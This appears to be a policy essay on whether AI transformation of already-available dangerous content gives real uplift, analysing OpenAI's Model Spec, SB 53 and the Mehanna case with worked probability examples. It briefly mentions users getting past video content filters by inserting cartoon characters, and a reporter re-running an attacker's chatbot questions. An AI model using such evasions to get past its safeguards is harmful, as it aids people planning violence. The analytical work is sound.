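# When transforming already-available content counts as meaningful uplift

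## The argument that the material is already available

When an AI system helps someone with dangerous material, its defenders often answer that the material was already public, so the help changed little. This argument applies most directly to transformation, which means changing the form of supplied or public content by translating, summarising, correcting or reformatting it, or turning it into code. OpenAI made the argument briefly in January 2025, after an explosion in Las Vegas. On New Year's Day, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel just before the truck blew up, slightly injuring seven people. Within a week, the police announced that he had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to help plan the explosion, and the sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called this a "game-changer", according to MPR News' *Man who exploded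 Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had responded with "information already publicly available on the internet". Its fuller statement, reproduced in a news report stored in the AI Incident Database, added that the chatbot had also warned against harmful or illegal activities.

At first nobody outside the investigation and the company could check this. Lazzaro (2025) pointed out that month, in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, that the police had described Livelsberger's questions but not ChatGPT's answers. A Las Vegas Review-Journal reporter then put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT for *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). It answered 21 in depth, all in under eight minutes, and declined one as a breach of its usage policies. The rerun can't show what Livelsberger read, since a chatbot's answers vary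 between runs, but it gives some idea of how little work the questions took him.

The experts the newspaper asked disagreed. Andrew Maynard, who studies technology transitions at Arizona State University, saw "nothing there that he couldn't have found elsewhere", and would have worried only about hard-to-get information, such as information on biological weapons. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought some of the answers were plainly ones a model should refuse to give. Her complaint does not depend on whether the facts were public. She argued that if OpenAI's models give out dangerous information when the company does not want them to, its controls are too weak.

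OpenAI has since used the same defence. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University, and state authorities later disclosed that ChatGPT had given the shooter information relevant to the attack. (Phoenix Ikner, the student whom prosecutors have charged, has pleaded not guilty.) When the widow of one victim sued, OpenAI answered that the chatbot had given factual responses that anyone could find "broadly across public sources on the internet" (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). The company has also asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Liability is for the court to decide, but whether the answers made any difference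 to what the gunman could do is a separate, empirical question.

### What the argument assumes

Spelled out, the argument has two premises. The requester already has the content or can lawfully get it. And other tools could do the same work on it: a search engine, a dictionary, a bilingual friend, a rival company's model. It follows that the output adds almost nothing to what the requester could have done anyway. Both of OpenAI's statements assert only the first premise, and the listener has to supply the second. (OpenAI's written rules for its models contain a more careful version.)

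"Available" can mean two things. Content is theoretically available if it exists somewhere that the public may lawfully reach. It is practically available to a particular person if that person can find, read, understand and use it with the time, skill and money they have. A technical report in Hungarian on a university library shelf is theoretically available to everyone but practically available to few. The difference is due to friction, which is the time, effort, skill or money needed to use available content. Theoretical availability is easy to show, usually with one link, but the argument's conclusion requires practical availability.

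Uplift is how much a given kind of help increases a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with a baseline of what they could do without that help. Anyone who says "the output adds almost nothing" is therefore claiming that uplift is close to zero, and should explain what baseline they are using.

A defender of this argument can say that friction may once have protected a foreign-language text, but free translation software removed that protection years ago, and someone refused by one chatbot can paste the page into another program within a minute. If so, refusal stops hardly anyone who means harm, but it stops or at least delays the court translator with a threatening letter to translate, the moderator who must decide tonight about a post in a language she cannot read, and the student who wants to know what an extremist pamphlet argued. OpenAI also pointed to the number of legitimate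 users in the Florida case. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports the company's statement that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes.

Safety measures can do more than delay researchers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that these measures in closed models complicate some studies and make others impossible. Their example is a 2022 project that set out to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. It used models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the outputs it was meant to study.

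Taken this way, the argument is serious. Where both premises hold, refusing has a downside and no benefit.

### Library or tutor

David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that people could have asked the same question about the public library three or four decades ago. He added that the comparison is imperfect, because with a search engine Livelsberger would have had to sort through results and read documents to find the pieces of information he wanted, while ChatGPT gave him those pieces directly.

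Critics base their main reply on that difference. Someone with a library book still has to find the right page, follow it, notice its errors and work out how it applies to the case in hand. A tutor does much of this for the pupil and also answers follow-up questions. The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation* reports that the plaintiffs in Florida made a legal version of this argument, describing ChatGPT as an active product that shapes conversations rather than passively responding. Lazzaro makes the same point with video. People had used an AI tool to insert cartoon characters into real footage of mass shootings to get past content filters. Ordinary editing software can produce the same clips, but only for someone who has bought an expensive package and learned to use it, while the AI tool requires only a typed sentence.

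The strength of this argument depends on what the model did in the particular case. Some of Livelsberger's questions were about what state law allowed, and a search engine answers those about as fast as a chatbot, so the model only retrieved information quickly. But when a model picks out the part of a confused document that matters to a particular reader and corrects it, it helps as a tutor would, and the reader wouldn't get that help from a link to the original document.

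### Marginal risk

The comparison with a baseline entered the policy debate mainly as "marginal risk". In February 2024, governments were deciding how to treat open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. Kapoor and colleagues proposed asking how much these models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how hard the new risk is to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They assessed seven published misuse studies against this framework and found six incomplete.

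The paper makes the already-available argument in one of its examples, where a model that supplies biological information found on Wikipedia merely duplicates an existing risk. But its framework does not always support that argument. The paper works through two cases in full. It judged the added risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. It judged the added risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but once somebody has tuned an open model for the purpose, non-experts can use it far more easily than Photoshop. In the paper's assessment, the added risk came entirely from this greater ease of use, since the capability was not new.

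The first verdict is also out of date, as any verdict about marginal risk eventually will be. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that the AI available at the time raised total risk in seven of nine kinds of cyberattack. These figures are modelled, mostly from simulated experts, and the paper warns against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

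*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still weighs the benefits of openness against its marginal risks. But the idea of marginal risk has a problem that bears directly on the second premise. Microsoft's safety framework considers what a model adds to "currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes one company's assessment depend on the risk tolerance of others. And if each new model is compared with the one released before it, every step can be small while the total difference from a world without any of them grows large. "Another tool could have done it" may be true because of a series of earlier releases that were each defended in the same way.

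### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

If a person's chance of success is *p*₀ at the baseline and *p*₁ with help, uplift can be reported as a difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or as a ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same event. Murray and colleagues use the ratio, which they call efficacy uplift, and their baseline is a world in which attackers have no AI or get negligible benefit from it.

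Take an invented case. A person wants to misuse a published document in a foreign language and must get through five steps. The chance of finding the document is 0.5, of reading it 0.2, of selecting the relevant part 0.5, of correcting its errors 0.1, and of carrying out the result 0.2. Every step is necessary, so the chances multiply:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001

Now an AI model translates the document perfectly, and the chance of reading it rises from 0.2 to 1.0:

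0.5 × 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.005

The translation has made success five times as likely, raising the rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. Both the fivefold ratio and the 0.4-point increase are correct, though a critic will quote the ratio and a defender the increase. The ratio shows how much of the obstacle the help removed. To estimate the added expected harm, one multiplies the 0.4-point increase by the number of attempts and the damage each success would do.

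In a chain like this, the ratio depends only on the step that the help improves, and it can never exceed one divided by that step's starting chance. Perfect help with reading multiplies the chance of success by five, with correcting by ten, and with finding by only two. The gain in percentage points also depends on the other steps. If a specialist who is certain to manage the last three steps gets the same translation, the chance of success goes from 0.1 to 0.5. That is again a factor of five, but the gain is 40 percentage points, a hundred times the earlier one. A specialist who already reads the language gains nothing from the translation.

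If a later step, such as "carry out", has probability zero, the translation changes nothing either, because the product is 0 with or without it. A very small probability has nearly the same effect. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes this point about biological attacks, where even very large uplift at the informational stages may not raise the overall chance of success by much while the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed. In the invented chain, perfect help with all four informational steps would raise the chance of success from 0.001 to only 0.2, because "carry out" would still limit it.

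Writers on biological risk disagree about how reassuring this is. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that some think an AI tool adds real-world risk only if it affects the chain by itself. The paper sides instead with a 2020 analysis by Sandberg and Nelson, who showed mathematically that easing several steps raises the chance of success because it in effect shortens the chain. Their result assumes that events and actors follow a power law. The arithmetic above partly supports them, since easing any step raises the product unless another step is at zero. Whether the increase is large enough to worry about depends on the hardest remaining step.

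The second premise can also be included in the calculation. Suppose the person could have used a free translation program that gives a 0.9 chance of a readable text. If that chance is independent of the existing 0.2 chance of getting through the reading step, the chance that at least one route works is 0.2 + 0.9 − (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.92. The baseline for the whole chain becomes 0.0046. The AI model's perfect translation still raises it to 0.005, but the ratio shrinks from 5 to about 1.09 and the gain to 0.04 percentage points. The defender is therefore right about a person who can use such a program, but wrong by a wide margin about someone who has no such program or whose text such programs garble.

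The calculation treats the five steps as independent, but they seldom are, because the same training helps a person with several of them. Suppose a thousand people make the request and a hundred of them can correct the errors, which is the 0.1 in the chain. Suppose also that those hundred are trained and can select the right part and carry out the result. Only they can finish, since nobody else can correct the errors. The average chance at each step is unchanged, but the effect of the translation now depends on which of the thousand can read the language.

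| How the skills fall together | Success before translation | Success after | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps independent | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | 0.4 |
| The trained hundred have the last three skills; reading is unrelated | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| The same, and all of the hundred read the language | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| The same, and none of the hundred reads it | 0% | 5% | undefined | 5 |

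Multiplying the estimates works if each one is the chance of a step given success in the step before, which is the form Murray and colleagues ask their experts to use. But help with one step changes who reaches the next. In the third row, 200 people can read the document before the translation and half of them are trained, so a reader has a 0.5 chance of getting through the remaining steps. After the translation, all 1,000 can read it, and that chance drops to 0.1. Someone who raised "read" to 1.0 and left the later number at 0.5 would report a fivefold uplift where there was none. The fourth row has the same five averages but can lead to the opposite mistake, an understated uplift, because the only people able to do harm were those who could not read the document before the translation.

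## Two rules that exempt available material

OpenAI and California have each written a version of the already-available argument into a rule. OpenAI's rule covers what its models may do with text a user supplies. California's covers which dangers the largest AI developers can leave out of catastrophic risk assessments. Both rules contain conditions that OpenAI's statements about Las Vegas and Florida lacked, and most hard cases depend on those conditions.

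### OpenAI's exception for supplied text

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) divides content that the models should not normally produce into three groups. Prohibited content, which includes only sexual content involving minors, is never allowed. Sensitive content, such as erotica and gore, is allowed in appropriate contexts, such as medicine or history. Restricted content includes sensitive personal data and information hazards. The term "information hazard" usually means any risk that arises from spreading true information, but OpenAI's rule mainly covers detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property.

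The model should refuse to provide restricted content even when the user has a good reason for asking. A historian who wants a methamphetamine recipe with exact quantities and temperatures should get the same refusal as anyone else, though the model may give a general overview of the drug. But if the historian pastes the recipe into the conversation, the model should translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode or reformat it, or correct its grammar, on request. This exception has "root" authority, the highest level in the Spec, so developers and users cannot override it.

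OpenAI gives two reasons, which are the two premises of the already-available argument. The first is that if the user already has access to the content, "the incremental risk for harm in transforming it is minimal". The second is that many tools without advanced AI can encode, format, spell-check or translate a text. OpenAI also mentions that refusal would hinder content moderators and people who label data, because they need sensitive material translated and sorted.

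Under the exception, the model may output only material drawn from the user's own input, so it may not add new disallowed content, refine dangerous details, or create or infer missing parts. It also may not clarify or correct instructions intended for harmful or illicit activities, or use a link or title to fetch disallowed content that the user has not pasted in. These limits follow quite closely from the reasons for the exception, because each of these actions would give the user something they had not supplied.

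Other rules still apply. The model should refuse a user who reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would have given the same information in another context. Nor does pasting a plan into the conversation permit the model to carry it out, however the user describes the task, because the exception covers information, not actions. OpenAI also relies on measures outside the model, such as blocking particular requests and monitoring for unusual activity, reasoning that a model often lacks the context to judge misuse.

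OpenAI has revised the Spec at least three times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision added principles for teenage users, and the August 2026 revision covered teenagers again, along with false premises and the limits of what models can do. The largest revision came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI reorganised the document around five values and began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". OpenAI's note on that revision, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions clearer explanations of existing principles and some changed defaults. None of the three notes mentions the transformation exception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and judged the two "philosophically and practically similar". That is some reason to expect that the exception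 survived, but the wording discussed here is from October 2025.

One idea in the October 2026 revision fits awkwardly with the exception. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now wants the model to grasp what people actually want rather than follow instructions word for word. Someone who asks for a translation of a page with an obvious misprint presumably wants the misprint fixed, and a good translator would fix it in a cake recipe. But if the page describes a dangerous procedure, the exception requires the model to leave the mistake in. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so how they handle such a page in practice has to be tested.

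### One document, four requests

A hypothetical example is a twelve-page Hungarian report from the 1960s on making a toxic compound. Two of its figures are misprinted and one step is missing. A university library has scanned it and put it online. The user reads no Hungarian, has no training in chemistry and gives no reason for asking.

Suppose he pastes in the report and asks for a translation. Under the exception, the model should comply unless the translation would help create a weapon of mass destruction, which OpenAI lists among the harms its models must never facilitate. The argument that users "already have access" to the content gives little support for complying here, because he has the text but can't learn anything from it until somebody translates it. The case for complying therefore depends on whether simpler tools could produce the translation. They usually can if the report is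 in clean printed Hungarian, but they may not if it is a faded carbon copy or in a language that free translation programs handle badly. The exception doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI treats disallowed content in another language or in cipher as the same thing as the content itself. This is sensible when someone asks for a forbidden recipe in Latin to get around the ban, because a person who chooses Latin can presumably translate it back. The exception also treats a text and its translation as nearly equivalent, but that is doubtful here because the user did not choose Hungarian and cannot translate it.

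If he asks for a summary in his own language, the model should again comply, but the reasons are weaker because only his already having the material justifies it. OpenAI includes summarising in its list of permitted transformations, but not in its list of jobs that simpler tools can do (encoding, formatting, spell-checking and translation). The omission is reasonable, since deciding what matters in twelve technical pages takes some understanding of the subject, and older summarising software mostly copied out sentences that looked important.

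"Summary" also covers two very different outputs. One is a paragraph saying that the report describes a method, who wrote it and what became of the work. Nobody could carry out the method from that paragraph, so it would be less dangerous than the original. The other is a single page of steps, with the history, abandoned experiments and digressions removed. That page might add no facts to the report and still save an untrained reader from mistakes in picking out the steps. OpenAI's ban on "refining dangerous details" may exclude the second kind, depending on whether selection counts as refinement, which the Spec does not specify.

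If he asks the model to repair the report by correcting the misprints and supplying the missing step, the model should refuse, because he does not have a working procedure and a spell-checker won't give him one. The exception is harder to apply when a single edit would both improve the text's grammar, which it allows, and clarify harmful instructions, which it forbids. For example, if a pronoun in a procedure might refer to either of two substances, fixing the sentence means deciding which one the reader should use.

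It is also unclear whose intention counts. The ban on correction applies to instructions "intended" for harmful or illicit activities, but the Hungarian chemists may have been working on pest control. If the user's intention is what matters, the model usually can't know it, and OpenAI tells its models never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The separate rule on information hazards mostly resolves this problem, because a missing step, once supplied, is a new dangerous detail whatever the chemists intended.

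Last, he might give only the report's title and ask the model to find the text and reproduce it. The model should refuse, even though the premises of the already-available argument look rather good here, since the scan is online and a search engine might find it in a minute. OpenAI does not explain this limit, but pasting a text at least proves that the user has found it, and takes an honest reader only a few seconds. Someone who can't find the report, or finds the wrong one, can't give that proof. The rule therefore preserves whatever protection comes from having to find the text.

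The invented five-step chain used earlier (finding 0.5, reading 0.2, selecting 0.5, correcting 0.1, carrying out 0.2) gives a rough idea of how these requests compare. A user who pastes the text has already found it, so his chance of finding it is 1. Suppose that each kind of help is perfect, the summary is a list of steps in the user's language, and the repaired version stays in Hungarian. As before, a free translation program raises the chance of success at the reading step to 0.92.

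| Request | OpenAI's rule | Chance of success, no translation program | Chance of success, free program to hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the pasted text | Comply | 0.2% → 1% | 0.92% → 1% |
| Summarise the pasted text | Comply, unless selecting counts as refining | 0.2% → 2% | 0.92% → 2% |
| Repair the pasted text | Refuse | 0.2% → 2% | 0.92% → 9.2% |
| Retrieve the text from its title | Refuse | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.46% → 0.92% |

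The figures are made up, and different ones would rank the requests differently, but they illustrate what each of OpenAI's reasons can support. For a user with a translation program, the model's translation adds almost nothing, as OpenAI argues. The summary still more than doubles his chance of success, because the program helped him read the report but did not tell him which parts to use. For a user without such a program, the permitted summary helps exactly as much as the forbidden repair.

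OpenAI's reasons don't support treating translation and summary alike. They support exempting translation where ordinary tools do it well, and summaries that leave the reader with less usable detail than the source. They give much less support to exempting summaries that condense a procedure into the parts needed to carry it out. A rule that followed these reasons more closely would depend on whether the output is easier to act on than the input.

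OpenAI could answer that such a rule would be harder to apply. A model can check whether the user has pasted a text, but not whether he knows chemistry or has a translation program open. And a moderator with a queue of foreign-language documents needs summaries even more than translations, since nobody has time to read every page. This is a decent argument for keeping summaries in the exception, but it doesn't require the model to write summaries that read like checklists. A moderator can decide what to do with a document once he knows its subject, how detailed it is and whether it seems serious.

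### Information the Spec protects even when it is public

Under OpenAI's privacy rule, by contrast, the model should decline requests for a person's private or sensitive details "even if the information is available somewhere online". In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the email addresses, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company called Acme. The model should offer a more respectful way of contacting the company and withhold the private details, including any that have leaked onto the internet. It should also give a Toronto resident the number of the mayor's office but not the mayor's personal number.

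The rule treats theoretical availability as irrelevant. A leaked credit card number is on the internet in the same sense as the Hungarian report, but OpenAI evidently thinks that producing the number on request has an effect that its presence on an obscure page did not. If that reasoning is sound for a phone number, it is hard to see why it wouldn't apply to other available material.

The transformation exception still applies to personal data that the user supplies. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet file with each person's name, class year and phone number, and the model should produce it. The model can therefore give a user a phone number from their own file that it would withhold from someone who didn't already have it. This is sensible enough for a single number, but a spreadsheet of ten thousand people can also go straight into dialling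 or mailing software, which the original PDF could not. That is useful to a fraudster as well as to a class secretary planning a reunion. OpenAI tells the model to assume that users have the right to supply what they upload, and its terms of use forbid users to violate other people's rights.

Public availability doesn't settle other cases in the Spec either. The model should decline to provide the full lyrics of a copyrighted song, even though any search engine will find them, because OpenAI wants it to respect creators' rights. It should also refuse to give the volume of a spherical bomb to a user who says he is building one, although the formula is in school geometry books and the answer would provide almost no uplift. OpenAI's reason is that helping someone who has announced an illicit purpose would amount to endorsing it.

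This makes OpenAI's public defence of ChatGPT look odd. After the Las Vegas explosion and the Florida shooting, the company pointed out that the information was public. But the Spec's ban on dangerous, actionable steps exempts only text that the user supplies, and neither of OpenAI's statements was about supplied text. A model following the Spec therefore could not justify a recipe by saying that it was on the web. Both events came before the October 2025 version, and the answers may have been within the rules because the Spec lets models give neutral facts that have legitimate uses.

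In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic treats availability as a matter of degree. Claude is meant to weigh how much its help adds to what is freely available, along with other factors such as the probability of harm, how severe and reversible the harm would be, and whether the answer would give step-by-step instructions or general information. Since Claude usually can't check who is asking, Anthropic also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message.

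Under such an approach, whether the model should translate the Hungarian report depends on how much harm the compound could do. If it irritates the eyes, public availability may be enough to justify a translation. If it could kill a crowd, availability counts for less, because even a small increase in a small probability matters when the harm is that large. This approach distinguishes between the two kinds of summary better than OpenAI's exception does, but it requires the model to estimate what is freely available, and to whom. The model may know that a report exists in some archive without knowing that the scan is illegible, or that no one has translated it. OpenAI's test only requires it to check whether the text is in the conversation.

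### California's exclusion for public information

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, including one in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

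The definition excludes risk from information that a model outputs if that information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The law defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples.

The exclusion only narrows what the developer has to treat as catastrophic. It doesn't permit or forbid any particular answer, and it isn't a general defence for a company sued over a shooting. In practice, it probably affects testing. If a model answers a hard question about a pathogen and an ordinary textbook gives the same answer, the developer can argue that the answer is no sign of catastrophic risk under the law. A single translated report would seldom matter at a catastrophic scale, but a model's general ability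 to translate, condense and repair such reports might.

A year earlier Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill that excluded harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than the models it covered. In the later bill, the legislature dropped the reference to an ordinary person and added the requirement that the information be publicly available in a similar form. The two rules lead to different results in at least two situations.

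In the first example, a model repeats a page from a specialist handbook nearly word for word. The handbook is in English and on open shelves, but only a trained chemist can follow it. Under SB 53, the information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, so the risk falls outside the definition. SB 1047 would have raised the question of whether an ordinary person could reasonably access the information. An ordinary person can borrow the book, but it is less clear that they can get the information out of it, and the bill's wording left room for a critic to argue that they can't.

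A model might instead combine ten facts in order, each taken from a different popular and easily read website. An ordinary person can reach all ten sites, so the exclusion in SB 1047 might well have applied. Under SB 53, the test is whether the combined account exists elsewhere in a similar form, which it does not if nobody has published the facts together. SB 53 is therefore more lenient than SB 1047 about copying out difficult material, but stricter about combining easy material.

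Neither wording explicitly mentions practical availability. SB 1047 came closer by referring to a person, whose time, skill and money are limited. SB 53 partly covers it with the word "form", because the form of a text affects who can use it.

### Is a translation "substantially similar"?

SB 53 does not define "substantially similar", so these cases need some argument. A developer could start with the word "information", since the English version of the Hungarian report contains the same quantities and steps and nothing new. The developer could add that copyright law, which has a familiar "substantial similarity" test, counts translations, abridgments and condensations as derivative works. On this argument, a translation close enough to infringe is also close enough to count as similar under SB 53.

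The comparison with copyright is weaker than it looks. Copyright protects an author from people who exploit the work, and a translator exploits it even if few readers of the original could have read the translation. SB 53 is about whether a model contributes to a catastrophe, which depends on what readers can do. The legislature also could have excluded all information that is "otherwise publicly accessible", but it added a condition about form. If every output with the same factual content satisfied that condition, the condition would have no effect, and courts generally try to avoid reading a statute that way.

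On the better reading, a model's output is substantially similar to a public source if that source would serve the reader about as well. The model's English translation of the report is therefore substantially similar to an English translation that someone has already published. If the report exists only in Hungarian, the translation is not substantially similar for a reader who doesn't know Hungarian, though a court might be reluctant to accept a test whose result depends on the reader. SB 53, unlike its predecessor, has no ordinary-person standard that the court could use instead.

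The same approach works for summaries. A short description of the report's subject will resemble a library catalogue entry or a published review, but a clean list of steps drawn from twelve muddled pages has no public equivalent unless somebody else has made such a list. The result is clearer still for corrections. If the authors published an erratum, the corrected report is already public except for its layout. If they never noticed the misprints, the corrected figures are not "otherwise publicly accessible", so the developer can't rely on the exclusion, regardless of form.

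These results are fairly good, and better than those of simply arguing that the material is already available. The test treats an unpublished correction as new and a reprint as old, and the status of translations and summaries depends on what else a reader could find. Its weakness is that the law relies on developers to apply it, and a developer who prefers the generous reading can reasonably argue for it.

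The exclusion also applies only to risk from information. Suppose a user works through the Hungarian report with a model over several weeks, describing what went wrong at each attempt, and the model explains each failure from standard textbooks. Every sentence the model produces may have a close match in print. But the definition of catastrophic risk refers to expert-level assistance, and the assistance here lies in selecting the explanation this user needs at each point, which no library offers in a similar form. A developer who checked each answer against the web separately would miss that assistance.

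The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, instead includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors in its description of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. A translation or a repair can lower a barrier whether or not the original was public, so this wording doesn't require deciding what counts as a similar form. It does require judging how much the barrier fell, which is an empirical question and often a hard one.

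### "Another model would do it anyway"

Under SB 53, the public source must be something other than a foundation model, so a developer can't cite a rival's chatbot. OpenAI's exception uses a similar baseline, because the other tools it mentions are those "without advanced AI capabilities". Microsoft's safety framework, by contrast, counts open-weight models among the tools already available.

Leaving these models out can seem unrealistic because it means measuring uplift as though a person whom ChatGPT refuses had no other help. That person can turn to an open-weight model, whose developer has little control over what people do with downloaded copies.

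The objection is strong for translation. Open-weight models can translate Hungarian, so any lead the best closed models have makes little difference. The objection is weaker for new abilities. If repairing the report takes a skill that only the newest closed model has, then for a while no other model could do it. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware or a rented server, which makes them harder to use.

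People who make this argument also tend to assume that other models would do whatever they are able to do. Suppose five companies have models that can repair the report, and each model independently refuses such requests 90% of the time. A user who tries all five has a 41% chance of getting at least one to comply (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). If one company stops refusing because the other four models can do the work, the user's chance rises to 100%, even though the company was right about the other models' abilities. In practice, models tend to refuse the same requests, so the user's initial chance would probably be below 41% and the increase larger.

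If another model already complies every time, the company's refusal changes very little for a user who knows about that model. But each of the five can use the same excuse. If all five comply, any one of them can truthfully say that its refusal would have made no difference, because the other four would have helped. Together they gave the user a working procedure, but none of them is counted as responsible when each is compared with a baseline that includes the other four.

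SB 53 leaves all foundation models out of the baseline, so it compares each company's model with a world in which the information comes from books, websites and other ordinary sources. This prevents small steps from one release to the next from adding up unnoticed, though the legislature may not have had that in mind. The drawback is that a company may have to assess and report a risk it can no longer do much about, because a downloadable model already creates the same risk. That seems acceptable for a disclosure law, since the public has an interest in knowing about the risk regardless of which company could have prevented it. But a decision about whether to refuse a particular user should include the open-weight model in the baseline, provided that this user could and would turn to it.

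The wording produces awkward results in some cases. A program built only to translate may not be a foundation model, because it lacks the required generality, so its output might count as an ordinary public source. If the company behind the program replaces its engine with a general-purpose language model, the program's translation of the same Hungarian page would no longer count. But once someone posts an AI translation of the report on a public website, the next developer can cite that website as a public source.

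## Translation and the prosecution of Tarek Mehanna

OpenAI lets its models translate text that a user supplies, partly because the user already has it. But a translation can also make a public text readable to people who don't know the original language. In December 2011, a federal jury in Boston convicted Tarek Mehanna, an American who had translated jihadist material into English, of supporting al-Qaeda. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites the conviction as an example of the legal trouble that translating extremist content can bring. However, the court record gives little support for using the case as an example of translation giving real help to people who mean harm.

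### What Mehanna translated

Mehanna grew up in a suburb of Boston and learned Arabic at home. In 2005 he began translating for At-Tibyan, a website whose members sympathised with al-Qaeda. The main text he translated was *39 Ways to Serve and Participate in Jihad*, an Arabic book that was already several years old. His lawyers on appeal called it religious rhetoric in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant Tarek Mehanna* (Willett, Manning and colleagues, 2012). The book tells Muslims to learn to swim and ride, to study first aid to support the troops, to pray for soldiers and to live simply. Mehanna also wrote English subtitles for a video of men preparing to fight American troops in Fallujah, Iraq.

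The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported his appeal. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (Segal, Wunsch and colleagues, 2012) described what he had translated as publicly available propaganda. The government disputed this for the video. According to *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Verrilli, Carlin and Palmer, filed by the Justice Department with the Supreme Court in July 2014), an At-Tibyan administrator sent Mehanna the video before its release and told him not to show it to anyone until then. The defence maintained that the original was already public. If the government is right, Mehanna was working on something the public could not yet see, though al-Qaeda plainly meant to publish it.

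Nobody seems to have disputed that the book was available in Arabic. But to show the translation's religious worth, the defence pointed out that it let English speakers read the Prophet's words. This is a fair point, but in making it the defence also conceded that the Arabic original had been of no use to those readers.

It is less clear what the translation enabled English readers to do that they couldn't do before. The book is not a military manual, and its advice that swimming is a useful skill is common knowledge. If the translation was dangerous, it was because it might persuade someone to fight. Uplift is an increase in ability, so a text that changes only what readers want to do gives them almost none. Al-Qaeda might still have gained some, because reaching English speakers would let it recruit from more people. Mehanna's own ability did not change, since he could already read the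 Arabic. Any estimate of the uplift from his work therefore has to specify whose ability it measures.

### The charges and the sentence

Prosecutors brought seven counts against Mehanna. Three were for giving, or conspiring to give, material support to terrorism, which includes money, weapons, training and services. One was for conspiring to kill people abroad, and three concerned lies to the FBI. Prosecutors offered the jury two grounds for the material-support counts.

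The case against Mehanna rested partly on a trip to Yemen, which Judge Bruce Selya described in the appeal opinion, *United States v. Mehanna* (2013). In February 2004, when he was 21, Mehanna flew to the United Arab Emirates with two friends. One soon went home, and the other went on with Mehanna to Yemen to look for a terrorist training camp. Prosecution witnesses testified that the aim was to get into Iraq and fight American soldiers there, while Mehanna said he had gone to study. A contact in Yemen told them the camps no longer existed after the September 11 attacks, and they left after a week.

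The other ground was the translations, which prosecutors called a "service" to al-Qaeda. The defence answered that the First Amendment protected them as speech. Willett and colleagues argued that Mehanna had never taken orders or money from al-Qaeda or had contact with it. He had also rejected some of al-Qaeda's central views, including its position on killing civilians, and At-Tibyan eventually expelled him for his dissent.

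The jury convicted him on all seven counts. In April 2012 the judge sentenced him to 17 and a half years in prison, followed by seven years of supervised release, according to the Department of Justice (2012). According to the government's brief, the judge gave the full 210 months for conspiring to kill people abroad, a count that rested only on the Yemen trip. He gave 180 months on each of the three material-support counts, to run at the same time, so striking out those counts would not have shortened the sentence.

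### Coordination with al-Qaeda

The trial judge, George O'Toole, told the jurors that independent advocacy was lawful even if it advanced al-Qaeda's goals. They could convict only if Mehanna had acted in coordination with al-Qaeda or at its direction. O'Toole took this test from *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld the ban on training and advising listed terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods such as negotiation.

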